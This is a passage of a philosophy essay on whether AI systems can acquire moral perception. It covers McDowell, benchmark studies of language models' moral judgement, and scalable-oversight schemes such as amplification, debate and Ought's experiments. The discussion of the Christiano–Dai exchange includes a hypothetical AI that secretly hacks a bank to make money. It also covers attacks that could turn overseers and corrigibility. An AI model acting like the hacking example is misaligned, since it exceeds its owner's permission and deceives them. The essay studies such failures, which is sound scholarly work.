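In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following", McDowell suggested that the pattern may be visible only from within a moral outlook. His opponents were non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes rather than state facts. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that they separate a word such as "courageous" into a description and an attitude of approval. An outsider who did not understand why anyone admires courage could then learn the description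 alone and apply it correctly to new cases. McDowell doubts that the outsider could do this. A soldier who charges a machine gun may be brave or merely reckless, and understanding what is worth admiring helps us tell which. David Wiggins made a similar point about humour. Funny things may share nothing that we could specify without mentioning amusement, yet people can learn to have a better sense of humour.

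This is a good answer to the comparison with random numbers. A child who learns "cruel" already knows what it is like to be hurt, and so begins partly inside the outlook that makes the examples alike. But the answer does not show that there is no pattern in non-moral terms. The child receives light and sound from other people, and her finite brain sorts the cases. Her success is good evidence of a pattern, at least for her own verdicts, if a pattern is any finite process that leads from the non-moral facts to the verdict, but it is no evidence of one if a pattern has to be something a person could grasp and state. Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem right about the first kind of pattern, and McDowell has little reason to deny it.

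Shapelessness is also not obviously unique to morality. Nobody can say what all chairs have in common using only size, shape and material, without mentioning sitting. Yet people learn the word, and machines have learned to recognise chairs in photographs.

### Why neural networks matter to the argument

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The developers choose the examples and the training method, but they do not choose the weights one by one or write down the rule the finished network uses to tell, say, one face from another.

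The network is nevertheless finite and mechanical, and a person could in principle work out its answers with pencil and paper. If those answers matched a wise person's judgement, the network's billions of weights would be a finite set of instructions for reproducing it, and the claim that no statable rules match that judgement would be false on a literal reading. But McDowell's argument concerns formulas that people might offer to explain what a virtuous person knows, and nobody could learn from a list of weights why a remark was cruel. Even if every explanatory formula goes wrong somewhere, a finite process of another kind might not.

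In *Artificial virtuous agents* (2021), the Lund University philosopher Jakob Stenseke answers the argument that machines cannot be virtuous because rules govern machines and virtue is uncodifiable. He replies that a system need not follow rules in the same sense as its parts. A biological neuron either fires or does not, depending on whether its signal is strong enough, but a brain with about 86 billion neurons can support the thought of a virtuous person. This refutes the argument, but it does not show that an artificial network could be virtuous, since a network could have unstated rules and still have poor judgement.

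A network also has the same problem as Wittgenstein's pupil. Its training examples fit many ways of going on, and it may have learned the wrong one. For example, if the people shouting in its training films were always the cruel ones, it could learn to respond to raised voices instead of cruelty. It would then pass every test that used similar films but miss a husband who humiliates his wife quietly.

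McDowell's outsider has to work from bare descriptions of what people did, whereas a language model learns from text by people who already describe events from a moral outlook. They write that a hostess snubbed a guest, not that she turned her head. If a model then uses "cruel" well in new cases, this does not prove that cruel acts share a non-moral pattern, because the writers had already sorted many acts in moral terms. It would be some evidence that a learner can follow the writers' use of the word without sharing their feelings, although it must in some sense pick up what those feelings are about.

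### Arguments that machines cannot have the skill

In a 2024 paper, the philosopher Joris Graff follows McDowell, Wiggins and others in defining moral sensitivity as an uncodified skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how. He argues that machines with fixed rules are too rigid to have this skill. Machines that learn from examples may generalise badly, because they have no place in what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the shared activities and reactions that let people learn what they do from examples. This seems the most useful of the sceptical arguments, since it predicts that errors will occur in cases unlike the training examples. But it shows only that such machines might fail to acquire the skill, not that they must. A language model has had access to an enormous written record of human life without living it, and nobody can tell by reasoning alone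 how much that record leaves out.

Ruth Groff and John Symons defend a stronger conclusion in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* They grant for the sake of argument that a machine could acquire good habits, because habits are regular and a model can learn regularities. They compare such a machine to a nice teenager. Full virtue also needs practical wisdom, which includes knowing when to break a rule and what to do instead. In one of their examples, you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day while he is away, but a band you have always wanted to hear is playing too far away for you to return the same night. The teenager insists that you keep your promise, while at least some adults would forgive you for going.

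They argue that a model trained on examples of respect and examples of fairness would still have to learn which should prevail in a given case. They ask whether that ability, if a third set of examples taught it, would itself need ranking. Chatbots of the time gave their argument some support. For example, DeepMind trained Sparrow to follow 19 rules, but it could not decide between them when they conflicted.

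The regress arises only if the model learns respect and fairness separately and then looks for a principle to rank them. A model that learns from whole cases, in which people have already weighed respect against fairness, can learn to weigh them too. A current language model would probably handle the geranium case by suggesting asking a neighbour to water them.

Groff and Symons also say that practical wisdom is by definition a power that nobody can turn into a program. This relies on an Aristotelian metaphysics in which things act from powers that do not reduce to regular sequences, and they acknowledge that Kantians and utilitarians will find little of their argument conclusive. Readers who do not accept the metaphysics have no reason to accept the definition. The worry about conformity is a stronger objection. Training pushes a model's outputs towards what is normal or probable in its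 data, and Groff and Symons think the model cannot criticise that data. But a model trained on the opinions of Aristotle's contemporaries would presumably have accepted slavery, and Aristotle accepted it too, so conformity does not distinguish machines from most people.

Robert Sparrow objects on different grounds in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021). In his example, Adam must decide whether doctors should go to great lengths to save his father, who is in a coma. If they do not, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice and sleeps soundly. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate compound interest, and Charles, who follows a good mechanic's advice about his car. Sparrow thinks Brian and Charles behave sensibly but Adam's thinking is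 shallow, because the decision about his father belongs to him in a way that a sum does not belong to Brian.

Sparrow adds that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it, so machines can offer only a "shallow simulacrum" of ethics. He accepts that Adam may seek advice, and thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice.

His example shows that Adam should not hand over the decision, but it doesn't show that the app would advise him badly. Zack spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. If the app pointed out that the father's theory and the way he lived support different decisions, this would help Adam as much as hearing it from a friend. A friend could also sit with him at the hospital, which may matter more than the advice. An amplified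 adviser could make many such observations, and the objection would apply only if Hugh stopped thinking once he had them.

### Attempts to approach practical wisdom

In a 2016 talk, *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor said that artificial practical wisdom would need general moral understanding, perceptiveness about the situation at hand, fitting emotions, a proper moral perspective, imagination, prudent deliberation and moral choice. She thought that artificial agents had none of these. The closest they came was AlphaGo's skill at finding means to a fixed end, and the Go program had no grasp of what its game meant. She considered artificial practical wisdom unrealisable for the foreseeable future but still worth keeping as an ideal, because it would help engineers see where simpler designs were too rigid.

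Her list holds up better today than her assessment. Current language models can discuss moral ideas competently and plan ahead, so they have at least partial versions of two items on the list. It is far less clear that they have anything like fitting emotions. Aristotle would say this matters because a person's emotions affect which facts they notice.

Stenseke gives up on the full human version. He notes that a survey of more than 50 attempts to build ethics into machines found none that focused mainly on virtue. He proposes systems that learn from cases which dispositions their role calls for, so that a robot in a care home would develop different virtues from a self-driving car. The idea draws on moral functionalism. In the version Jackson and Pettit defend in *Moral Functionalism*, "right" names whatever property plays the role that ordinary moral thinking gives to rightness. If virtues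 are also roles, a learner might acquire them without being human. Jackson and Pettit therefore provide both an argument that there is a pattern and a way to describe what a machine would have to learn.

Stenseke suggests training such a system by rewarding it for *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for a flourishing life, which designers might define as increasing some moral good. But they would have to specify that good and how to measure it, which is as difficult as writing the moral code. Christiano's scheme avoids this problem by imitating good people, but Stenseke points out that people disagree about who is good.

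In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. Its main reason, which would have been familiar to Aristotle, is that rules fail to anticipate every situation and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic also worries that training a model on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help when a user discusses emotional matters, could teach the model that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The company admits that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. The constitution is evidence of what one developer wants, but not of how well the training achieves it.

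### Whether models pick out what matters

Most tests of moral judgement in language models use short stories that leave out irrelevant details, use morally loaded words such as "steal" and end with a dilemma, so the reader hardly needs to notice anything. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested what happens without this help.

Their first experiment used 12 stories from published collections. Six language models and 22 members of the public identified which features of a story mattered morally, explained how much each mattered and why, gave a conclusion, and listed what further information would be useful. The researchers chose the best human answer to each story. Then 590 other people, who were not told which answers came from a machine, compared answers in pairs and judged which was better on each of the five tasks. No model's answers were rated significantly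 worse than the human answers on any task.

For the second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 30 narratives from an unpublished collection of 351, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12. These stories avoided morally loaded words and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Professional philosophers also wrote answers, and 586 people compared the answers. The table gives the results for picking out the morally relevant features. A positive score means that raters preferred the model's answers to those from members of the public, and a dash means no significant difference.

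| Model | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | – |
| o1 | +0.24 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

The scores are on a logarithmic scale, and the lowest, −0.35, implies that raters would prefer the human answer about 59% of the time. Two models were also worse at weighing the features, but none was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. On its face, this supports the philosophers who put perception before reasoning, because the models fell behind in noticing what mattered.

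The experiment does not show why, because the new stories differed from the old ones in several ways at once. They were unfamiliar to the models, used plainer words and contained more clutter. Even so, three of the six models did no worse than the public. Using the best human answers made the comparison harder for the models, and raters may have reacted to style. The models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced them several times.

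The philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Either training in moral philosophy does not improve moral perception, which would be consistent with Aristotle's view, or members of the public cannot recognise better perception when they read it. If the second explanation is right, the public's votes are also a poor measure of the models.

Seth Lazar, one of the researchers, has since co-written a more optimistic paper, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026). It reanalyses MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good answer should cover. When models simply answered the dilemmas, they covered only around 60–75% of those points. Zhu and Lazar had models write the lists instead. On 100 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists captured 83.6% of the philosophers' points, GPT-5.4's 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's 89.0%. The models' lists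 also included 2.26 points that the philosophers had missed for every one of the philosophers' points that the models missed.

This is good evidence that models know what people usually consider relevant, but weaker evidence that they have a trained eye. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 85.7%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored only 54.1%. A test that a small, old model passes so easily probably rewards general knowledge of moral topics more than discernment. Many of the extra points were about how to argue, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting both sides fairly. The paper labels this group "practical wisdom or framing", which is much thinner than what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom. Without this group, the models' lead falls from 2.26 to about 1.6.

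Among the remaining differences, the philosophers more often mentioned effects particular to the case, such as what would happen to someone's career or to a relationship, while the models more often mentioned deception, dignity and humiliation. Humiliation or shame appeared only in a model's list 47 times and only in a philosopher's list 4 times. These models would at least have listed the joke at dinner as a concern. They might have done the same for a harmless joke, but the study did not test for that.

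Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers had made many points too specific. GPT-5.4 rewrote 44% of them in more general terms, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the changes, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, rose to 89.0, ahead of the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2. It is fair to stop requiring one particular line of argument. But if moral skill lies in seeing what is special about a case, making every requirement general may remove the part of the test that measured it. Using two of the tested models to make and check the changes also weakens the result.

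The paper accepts that a model could do well on its test and still fail where it has to discern what matters for itself. It cites other studies with worse results. In one, an irrelevant emotional detail shifted models' judgements by more than 30%. In another, models that watched first-person video were far worse than people at recognising which social norms applied. Watching such video is closer to seeing John's subway carriage than reading any story is.

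Models can also be misled by surface wording. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that rejects an explicit call to shoot immigrants but accepts a suggestion that people donate a boat so that immigrants can go home. They trained small models to work through what a remark implies, who would suffer from it and which values it offends, and report that this helped on kinds of material not included in the training. If so, written steps can improve a model's moral perception somewhat, much as a list of questions might have helped John.

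### Looking inside the models

All these tests judge what a model writes. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up Julia Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which means producing them for the right reasons. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling the two apart the facsimile problem, because a model could imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that if competence requires motivation and concern for others, current models lack it. Aristotle would agree, since he denied practical wisdom to clever people who wanted the wrong things. However, a helper in a tree first needs to notice the right things, and it might do so without concern for anyone.

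One way past the facsimile problem is to examine what happens inside a model before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, did this with three open models, the largest of which had about 7 billion parameters. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal signals whether a sentence involved a particular moral concern or was a matched neutral one. The six concerns included care, fairness, loyalty and authority, and each had 40 pairs of sentences. Each probe gives a direction in the space of internal signals, and the angles between these directions indicate how the model relates the concerns to one another.

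The average similarity between the six directions was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, against 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. This is between the near-identical directions we would expect if the model only detected moral topics in general and the unrelated ones we would expect if it treated each concern separately. The directions did not fall into the two groups that a leading psychological theory predicts, but the test was too weak to rule out that grouping.

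Reblitz-Richardson then used 300 short dilemmas that each set two concerns against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The direction for a dilemma was partly a combination of the directions for its two concerns, but most of it was specific to the conflict. This bears on the objection from Groff and Symons, who imagined a machine that holds two principles separately and cannot combine them. Even quite small models seem to represent a conflict between care and authority as more than the sum of the two concerns.

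A model can represent the conflict and still judge it badly, and a probe can show that the model contains the information but not whether the model uses it. Another language model wrote the sentences from hand-written examples, so they probably signalled their moral content clearly. Reblitz-Richardson also notes that the component the six directions share may reflect emotional charge in general rather than morality.

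## Splitting a skill among deliberators who each see a part

A person or a model with a skill that nobody can state may lose it when several copies share the work. Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, made this point about amplification with the example of translation. Much of what a translator knows is stored in the connections of her brain, where she can't look it up. She can use that knowledge only by seeing a whole sentence in context and translating it.

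A translator who reads all of the French sentence "Il a posé un lapin à sa sœur" writes "He stood his sister up". If a tree of copies sends "a posé" to one node, "un lapin" to another and "à sa sœur" to a third, each node can answer correctly. Every copy knows the idiom, but none has seen all of it, so the top node will conclude that he put down a rabbit for his sister.

### What Christiano conceded

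Christiano accepted the example but proposed to keep breaking tasks down, even though "we will lose certain abilities as we apply amplification". He called the person at each node an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions. A tree of such overseers might eventually know no French and be able to recommend only a dictionary.

He accepted this drawback for the sake of security. A long text can contain what he calls an attack, such as a clever argument or a threat that turns its reader against the rest of the group. Consulting ten copies of the reader doesn't help, because the same argument would persuade all ten. If every node reads only short, simple questions, people can check in advance that no question has this effect.

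Christiano hopes that enough overseers, each seeing only part of a problem, could still reason their way to good answers, even if by a strange route. Where they lack a skill, they could learn to use people who have it. They might hire a translator and store what they learn from her work. For a moral question, they could ask somebody who is good with people.

Dai replied that the same loss affects the tree's understanding of what a person wants, which it needs before it can do any of this. Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so a node that sees only fragments will take requests too literally without knowing it. To be helpful, a node must also use a general sense of what people are like to form a picture of the person asking, and balance the request against that person's other values. People can't inspect this knowledge in themselves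 any more than they can inspect their knowledge of French. Dai thinks outside experts don't solve the problem, because showing them a lot of material may corrupt them too, and showing them only a little won't get the tree all the information it needs.

In the discussion below the post, Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank because it does not know its owner would think this wrong. Christiano said he would count this as a failure of competence. He expected a competent system to avoid such an easy mistake, but did not think mistakes of this kind could be avoided in general. He wanted instead to guarantee that the system would try to help and would not obstruct people who wanted to correct it.

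That is a sensible aim for AI safety. But not knowing what someone would think wrong is a failure of moral perception, and Christiano's guarantee permits it. A tree of deliberators could meet his standard by being well-meaning and open to correction, even if it were rather obtuse.

### Ten words at a time

The argument depends heavily on how much each node may read. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders 2018) distinguishes two kinds of node. A high-bandwidth node is a person who reads ordinary text for between 15 minutes and a day and tries to help. A low-bandwidth node may read only messages from a fixed, finite set, whether the message is its initial question or a reply to a subquestion. It can pass longer material to other copies, but only without looking at it.

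Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ permitted messages would probably be safe from attacks and that a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. Saunders calculates that a message from the smaller set can hold about 10 words of typical English or 6 pixels of a greyscale image, and one from the larger set about 38 words or 24 pixels. A 500-word description of a moral problem would therefore have to be split into about 50 pieces at the size Christiano thought probably safe, compared with 14 at the larger size. The 50 pieces would leave no room in any message for the question.

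Even 50 pieces may be too few. Typical English is predictable, so each word uses little of the allowance. If a message can be any combination of words from a vocabulary of 10,000, Saunders's figures fall to between 2 and 7 words, and the same description would need between 72 and 250 pieces. Real descriptions fall between these extremes, but the details that change a moral case are often ones nobody would have predicted.

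Saunders also points out that a low-bandwidth node doesn't need a person. A lookup table could replace the person if somebody worked out in advance the person's reply to every permitted message. With 10⁸ messages and half a minute for each, about 400 people could fill in the table in a year. With 10³⁰ they would never finish, though the table would still be finite. With the table filled in, a clerk with no moral sense could run the whole tree by looking up each message and passing on the reply. The tree would then be a mechanically applied code, and McDowell said no such code could match a virtuous person's judgement.

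This argument can easily prove too much. A wise person can also read only so many words in a day, so there is a finite table of her replies to every text of that length. The table would be absurdly large, but it would match her judgement perfectly. If uncodifiability meant that no finite list could agree with a wise person about cases described in a limited number of words, it would be false.

In the table for the day-long reader, each entry records a verdict on a whole case, so the table is only a record of her judgements. In the low-bandwidth table, each entry covers a fragment, and the tree reuses these entries to reach verdicts on cases that nobody considered when writing them. The low-bandwidth table is therefore a set of general rules laid down in advance. If no set of general rules, however large, can match a wise person's judgement, then a low-bandwidth tree cannot match it either.

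A more modest version of uncodifiability is only the claim that no formula a person could grasp will capture what a virtuous person knows. A hundred million entries combined over thousands of steps are not such a formula, so the tree could still succeed, as could a neural network. McDowell's evidence best supports this modest version. The lookup table therefore doesn't prove that the tree must fail.

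There is still good reason to expect less of the table than of a network, because a network can learn from whole cases, whereas people have to write the table's entries one fragment at a time. Saunders concludes that in low-bandwidth amplification, humans would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the machine would learn that, rather than really learning to reason from humans.

A defender could answer that a table with suitable entries for simple arithmetic can carry out any computation, including that of a network with excellent moral judgement. This is true, but the judgement would then come from the network, and the wise person who wrote the entries would have contributed only arithmetic. Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed a similar objection in a critique that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, published with Christiano's replies. He argued that if good people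 operate the parts of a computer and none of them can see what the whole is doing, their goodness doesn't carry over to what it does. He compared them to the man in John Searle's thought experiment who follows instructions for arranging Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese. The room seems to speak Chinese to people outside, but if its replies include a dinner order, the man can't make the order reflect his own tastes.

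Christiano replied that he had never relied on goodness passing upwards automatically. He thinks that harm comes from particular kinds of optimisation, which he hopes to keep out of the tree while making it more capable. He wrote that the remaining issue was "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work", which he wanted to settle by finding simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results and running the tests. This answers the worry that the tree might become malicious, but not the worry that it would make no use of the moral perception of the person it copied.

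### Kindness and fairness at separate nodes

High-bandwidth nodes avoid the lookup table, at least in practice, because each can read a page or a book and use whatever perception it has. If McDowell is right about virtue, though, how the tree divides the case still matters.

A case from McDowell suggests that it would be unwise to split the skill by giving each moral concern to a different helper. Someone's planned action will upset A, which a kind person would normally care about, but the fact that matters here is that B has a right. A person who was merely gentle with people's feelings would go wrong. So if kindness always leads to right action, a kind person must also be able to recognise rights and tell when they come first. The same is true of every other pair of virtues. McDowell concludes that the virtues all belong to "a single complex sensitivity", and that "kindness" and "fairness"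 are names we give to its different results.

A copy of a virtuous person has all of this sensitivity, whichever question it receives, so the tree can't separate her kindness from her fairness. But it can give a helper the facts about A's feelings without the facts about B's right, and that helper then has nothing to apply its sense of fairness to.

Suppose a widow has died and Helen, an old friend of the family, is the executor of her will. The widow's daughter Agnes nursed her for three years and in the last year borrowed £4,000 from her, which she has not repaid. Agnes is ashamed of the debt and has begged Helen not to mention it. Agnes's brother Ben, who inherits half the estate, has asked Helen why there is less money than he expected. He has also told a neighbour that the home carer, Marta, probably stole the money.

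A small tree consists of three copies of Helen, a wise person. The top node sends one helper the paragraph about Agnes and asks how much it would hurt her if Ben found out. The helper replies that Agnes is grieving and would be humiliated, which is a strong reason to say nothing. The other helper receives the terms of the will and Ben's letter, and replies that he is entitled to an account, but that he has lost only £2,000, is comfortably off and doesn't seem to be in a hurry. The top node reads both replies and decides to give Ben the total for now and leave out the loan unless he asks again.

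This is a humane answer to the question as the tree divided it, but it leaves Ben telling people that Marta is a thief. His remark to the neighbour concerned neither Agnes's feelings nor the terms of the will, so neither helper received it. Any of the three copies would have seen its importance at once if shown it.

A natural next step is to add a third helper for Marta. This helper reports that the accusation is unjust but that only one neighbour has heard it so far, which gives a fairly strong reason to tell Ben. The top node now has a strong reason to stay silent, a fairly strong reason to speak and Ben's weaker claim. If it simply adds these up, it might still favour silence. That would be a mistake, because Agnes's embarrassment is a good reason not to mention the loan to her cousins but seems to be no reason at all to let Marta take the blame.

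### Reasons that other facts silence

McDowell would say that Agnes's embarrassment is silenced. On his account, when a virtuous person sees what a situation requires, the considerations against it don't count as reasons there at all, rather than being outweighed. The danger facing the brave person at the burning house was one example. If silencing does occur, a helper cannot safely report how strong a reason is without knowing the rest of the case. The helper who read about Agnes said nothing untrue about her feelings, but it reported her embarrassment as a reason when it wasn't one.

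McDowell introduced silencing to preserve Aristotle's distinction between virtue and mere self-control. Vigani (2019), in *Virtuous Construal*, explains it with a man who drops a hundred-dollar bill without noticing. A self-controlled person walking behind him returns the money after resisting the wish to keep it. A virtuous person returns it too, but the fact that she could keep it unnoticed plays no part in her thinking. McDowell argues that if she had weighed that fact and found it insufficient, she would differ from the self-controlled person only in how strongly she was tempted.

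Many philosophers find this implausible. As Vigani reports, Simon Blackburn thinks it ascribes a god-like nature to the virtuous, and Jeffrey Seidman describes a shopkeeper who has struggled for years to keep his shop open and can now save it only by cheating. It would be strange if losing the shop suddenly didn't matter to him. Seidman thinks the shopkeeper suffers a real loss, though a smaller one than losing his honesty would be. These critics prefer to say that virtuous people have reasons on both sides and that some of these reasons override the others.

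Vigani replies that silencing applies only where virtue clearly requires something, and that the shopkeeper can admit his life will be worse in other ways without treating this as a reason to cheat. Some critics reject silencing but think they can still separate virtue from self-control by the absence of inner conflict. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that they are at most half right.

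The shopkeeper case does seem to be a problem for McDowell's language about loss. But the argument about the tree doesn't depend on this dispute, because it requires only that one fact can change how much another counts. Ridge and McKeever accept this, although they defend moral principles. In their example of the funny remark, a helper who doesn't know that it would humiliate someone will report a reason to make it. If every consideration had a fixed weight, as in a hiring formula, helpers could report the weights and the top node could add them. The more often one fact cancels or reverses the force of another, the less useful such reports are.

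McDowell's account suggests a better division of labour. On his view, every fact that could have been a reason plays a part before one stands out, even if the others are then silenced. So the top node does need to know how Agnes would feel. The helper should report that she would be humiliated and is still grieving, but not say whether Helen should therefore keep quiet. This fits Kuncel and colleagues' hiring studies, which found that people are better at collecting information than at combining it. Agnes's feelings may also affect how Helen tells Ben. For example, Helen might first give Agnes a day to tell him herself.

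Even then, somebody must decide which facts to collect. A helper asked to report only facts about Agnes would still have left out Marta.

### Letting the top node see everything

The simplest remedy, having the top node read the whole case, works only when the case is small. Helen's problem fits on a page, so the top node would notice Marta, but the other two nodes would add little and one wise person could do as well alone. Amplification is meant for questions too big for one person, such as what went wrong over ten years in a large hospital. There the top node would have to rely on other people's summaries.

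A more promising arrangement is to have each copy of Helen read the whole case and think about one aspect of it. The copy considering Agnes's feelings would then come across Ben's remark about Marta and could write back that the top node is asking the wrong question. McDowell's argument doesn't count against this arrangement, because each copy takes in the whole situation before it answers. Using several copies is still useful, since one could check the law on loans while another imagines the conversation with Agnes.

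This arrangement works only if each node has time to read the case. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read about 3,750 words in a quarter of an hour and 120,000, the length of a long novel, in an eight-hour day, with no time left to think. Few private moral problems need more reading than that, but most questions of public policy do. The one-day limit is also hard to relax. In the MIRI exchange, Yudkowsky explains that the developers need many examples of human answers to train the model and could not collect enough if every answer took a month.

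Letting nodes read more also makes the system harder to secure. Christiano limited nodes to short messages to protect them from attacks, and a node that can read a novel loses that protection. Saunders warns that people tend to imagine the high-bandwidth version when they ask whether amplification is plausible, and then borrow Christiano's confidence, which is mainly about the low-bandwidth version. A defender who answers McDowell by letting every node read the whole case therefore can't also rely on Christiano's main answer to attacks. Saunders mentions other ways to protect such a system, but they are further problems to solve.

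### Copying someone who is already wise

Another reply is that the tree doesn't have to produce moral perception, since every node already has it. Rafael Harth's *Intuition* uses the term cognitive primitives for the things a brain can do in one step, as far as its owner can tell. Most people have a primitive for working out where a ball will land. A chess master has primitives for judging positions, and the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had one that proposed solutions to problems other people couldn't solve in a month. On Harth's view, all thinking consists of such steps, and we speak of intuition when we can't explain a result afterwards, not because a special mental faculty produced it.

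Nobody can split a primitive, so a tree must either use the ones its human already has or help the human to acquire new ones. People usually acquire them by working through many examples over years, which is more time than any node has. Harth concludes that choosing an expert gives the tree a respectable set of primitives that it can't expand much.

This supports the defender up to a point. If Helen can see at a glance that an accusation matters more than someone's embarrassment, every copy of her can too, without being taught by the rest of the tree. But a primitive needs the right kind of input. The ball-catcher has to watch the ball, and a list of its positions would not help him much. Dai's translator needs a whole sentence for the same reason. Helen learned to judge people by dealing with them and hearing about them at length, so her copies may have her skill but be unable to use it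 on a brief extract with a question attached.

The difficulty about new primitives matters most for questions that nobody has much experience of. Helen has spent decades with families and may have an excellent eye for them, but neither she nor a thousand copies of her have such experience of machines that are more capable than people. The copies could work out a good deal by argument and by comparing the new questions with old ones. But if McDowell is right that a view of how to live shows itself in what stands out in particular cases, they would be relying on a perception formed in cases of a different kind.

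### Breaking a picture down to its pixels

Defenders of amplification also have a direct answer to the claim that perception can't be divided. Christiano described a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving, who was studying debate as a way to supervise AI systems. Two debaters argue about what is in a picture that the judge can't see. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. When the other disputes this, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge then looks at.

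Christiano had played three rounds and thought that an honest debater could win quite easily. In the passage that Saunders quotes, he takes this as strong evidence that amplification will be able to classify pictures, because the tree can follow the same chain of claims in the other direction, from pixels up to cats. People can recognise a cat but can't state how they do it. So if he is right, people can divide a perceptual skill even when nobody can write it down.

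The game shows that a judge can check a perceptual claim without having the perception, but not that a tree could find the claim in the first place. Both debaters look at the whole picture, and the honest one mentions the ears because he has already seen a cat. A tree that began from the pixels would have no one to tell it where to look, so it would have to try a great many combinations. That might be possible with enough nodes, but, as Saunders says, it would look very different from a person using their eyes.

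Moral disputes also tend to end differently from the picture game, where the debaters eventually reach a pixel and looking at it settles the matter. Helen and a cousin might agree on every word Ben said to the neighbour and still disagree about whether he was accusing Marta or only thinking aloud, with no smaller fact left to check. McDowell's hard cases end this way, with one person asking the other, "But don't you see?" A judge who shares Helen's moral outlook could still decide, but she would have to consider the whole remark in its setting, which is the kind of judgement the game was supposed to replace.

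Debate, unlike a simple tree, includes an opponent who wants to find what the other side left out. Someone arguing for telling Ben would have good reason to bring up Marta. If the tree included such an opponent, who had read the whole case, the outcome would depend less on how the top node divided the case.

### Ought's experiments

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, spent several years studying how far people can break thinking into small, mostly independent tasks, an approach it called factored cognition. In one experiment, Ought (2020) asked people to judge arguments about a text they had not read, with an opponent who had read it.

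The texts were film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. One expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false, such as that the film took a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert then built an argument that supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with short quotations. A different expert supplied quotations that undermined each step. Each judge saw one step, without the rest of the argument or the review, and estimated how likely it was to hold. The tree accepted a claim only if the judges accepted every step.

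| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| Smaller claims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

Judging the argument in steps was better than guessing. The judges rarely accepted a false claim, but they rejected more than half of the true ones. The researchers chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the results, separately for each row, and picked settings that kept false acceptances low. Other settings for the two-level arguments gave accuracies of 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55. The experiment was too small to tell whether the second level of argument helped. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought described the method as brittle.

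The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The judges saw accurate quotations calling the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review would know that the critic was insulting immature adults, since one of them had finished college and other remarks also suggested they were adults. But those remarks were scattered over the review, and the opponent could not fit them into a 200-character quotation.

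In another case, the argument showed that a critic was glad a film had spread abroad despite a ban in China, and that he had discussed its politics. It then concluded that he was glad its political message had spread, when he was actually pleased about its artistic treatment of history. No quotation could show that the evidence for this step was missing, and the judges didn't notice. Judges accepted nine false claims under one typical setting, and Ought thought that missing evidence of this sort had contributed to eight of them.

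True claims failed for a related reason. A critic can praise a film by describing it at length without ever saying that it is good, and a short quotation loses that effect. One paragraph describes a woman's run of small humiliations, including a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of the book she is reading. The paragraph makes the film sound rather fine, although no single sentence in it does. McDowell and Murdoch say something close to this about seeing a person or a situation, and here it happened with film reviews of about a page.

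Still, the experiment is weak evidence against splitting up moral judgement. The judges were ordinary participants, and copies of one careful reader would disagree with one another much less. The arguments had at most two levels, and opponents could only quote the text, though a single sentence of explanation would have exposed several of the errors. Ought proposed larger trees, opponents who could explain themselves and better instructions, but had not tried them. A defender can reasonably say that first attempts often go badly. But explanations would help because someone who had read the whole review could say what the extracts left out. If a case were so large that nobody had read all of it, nobody could do this.

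### Programming in relays

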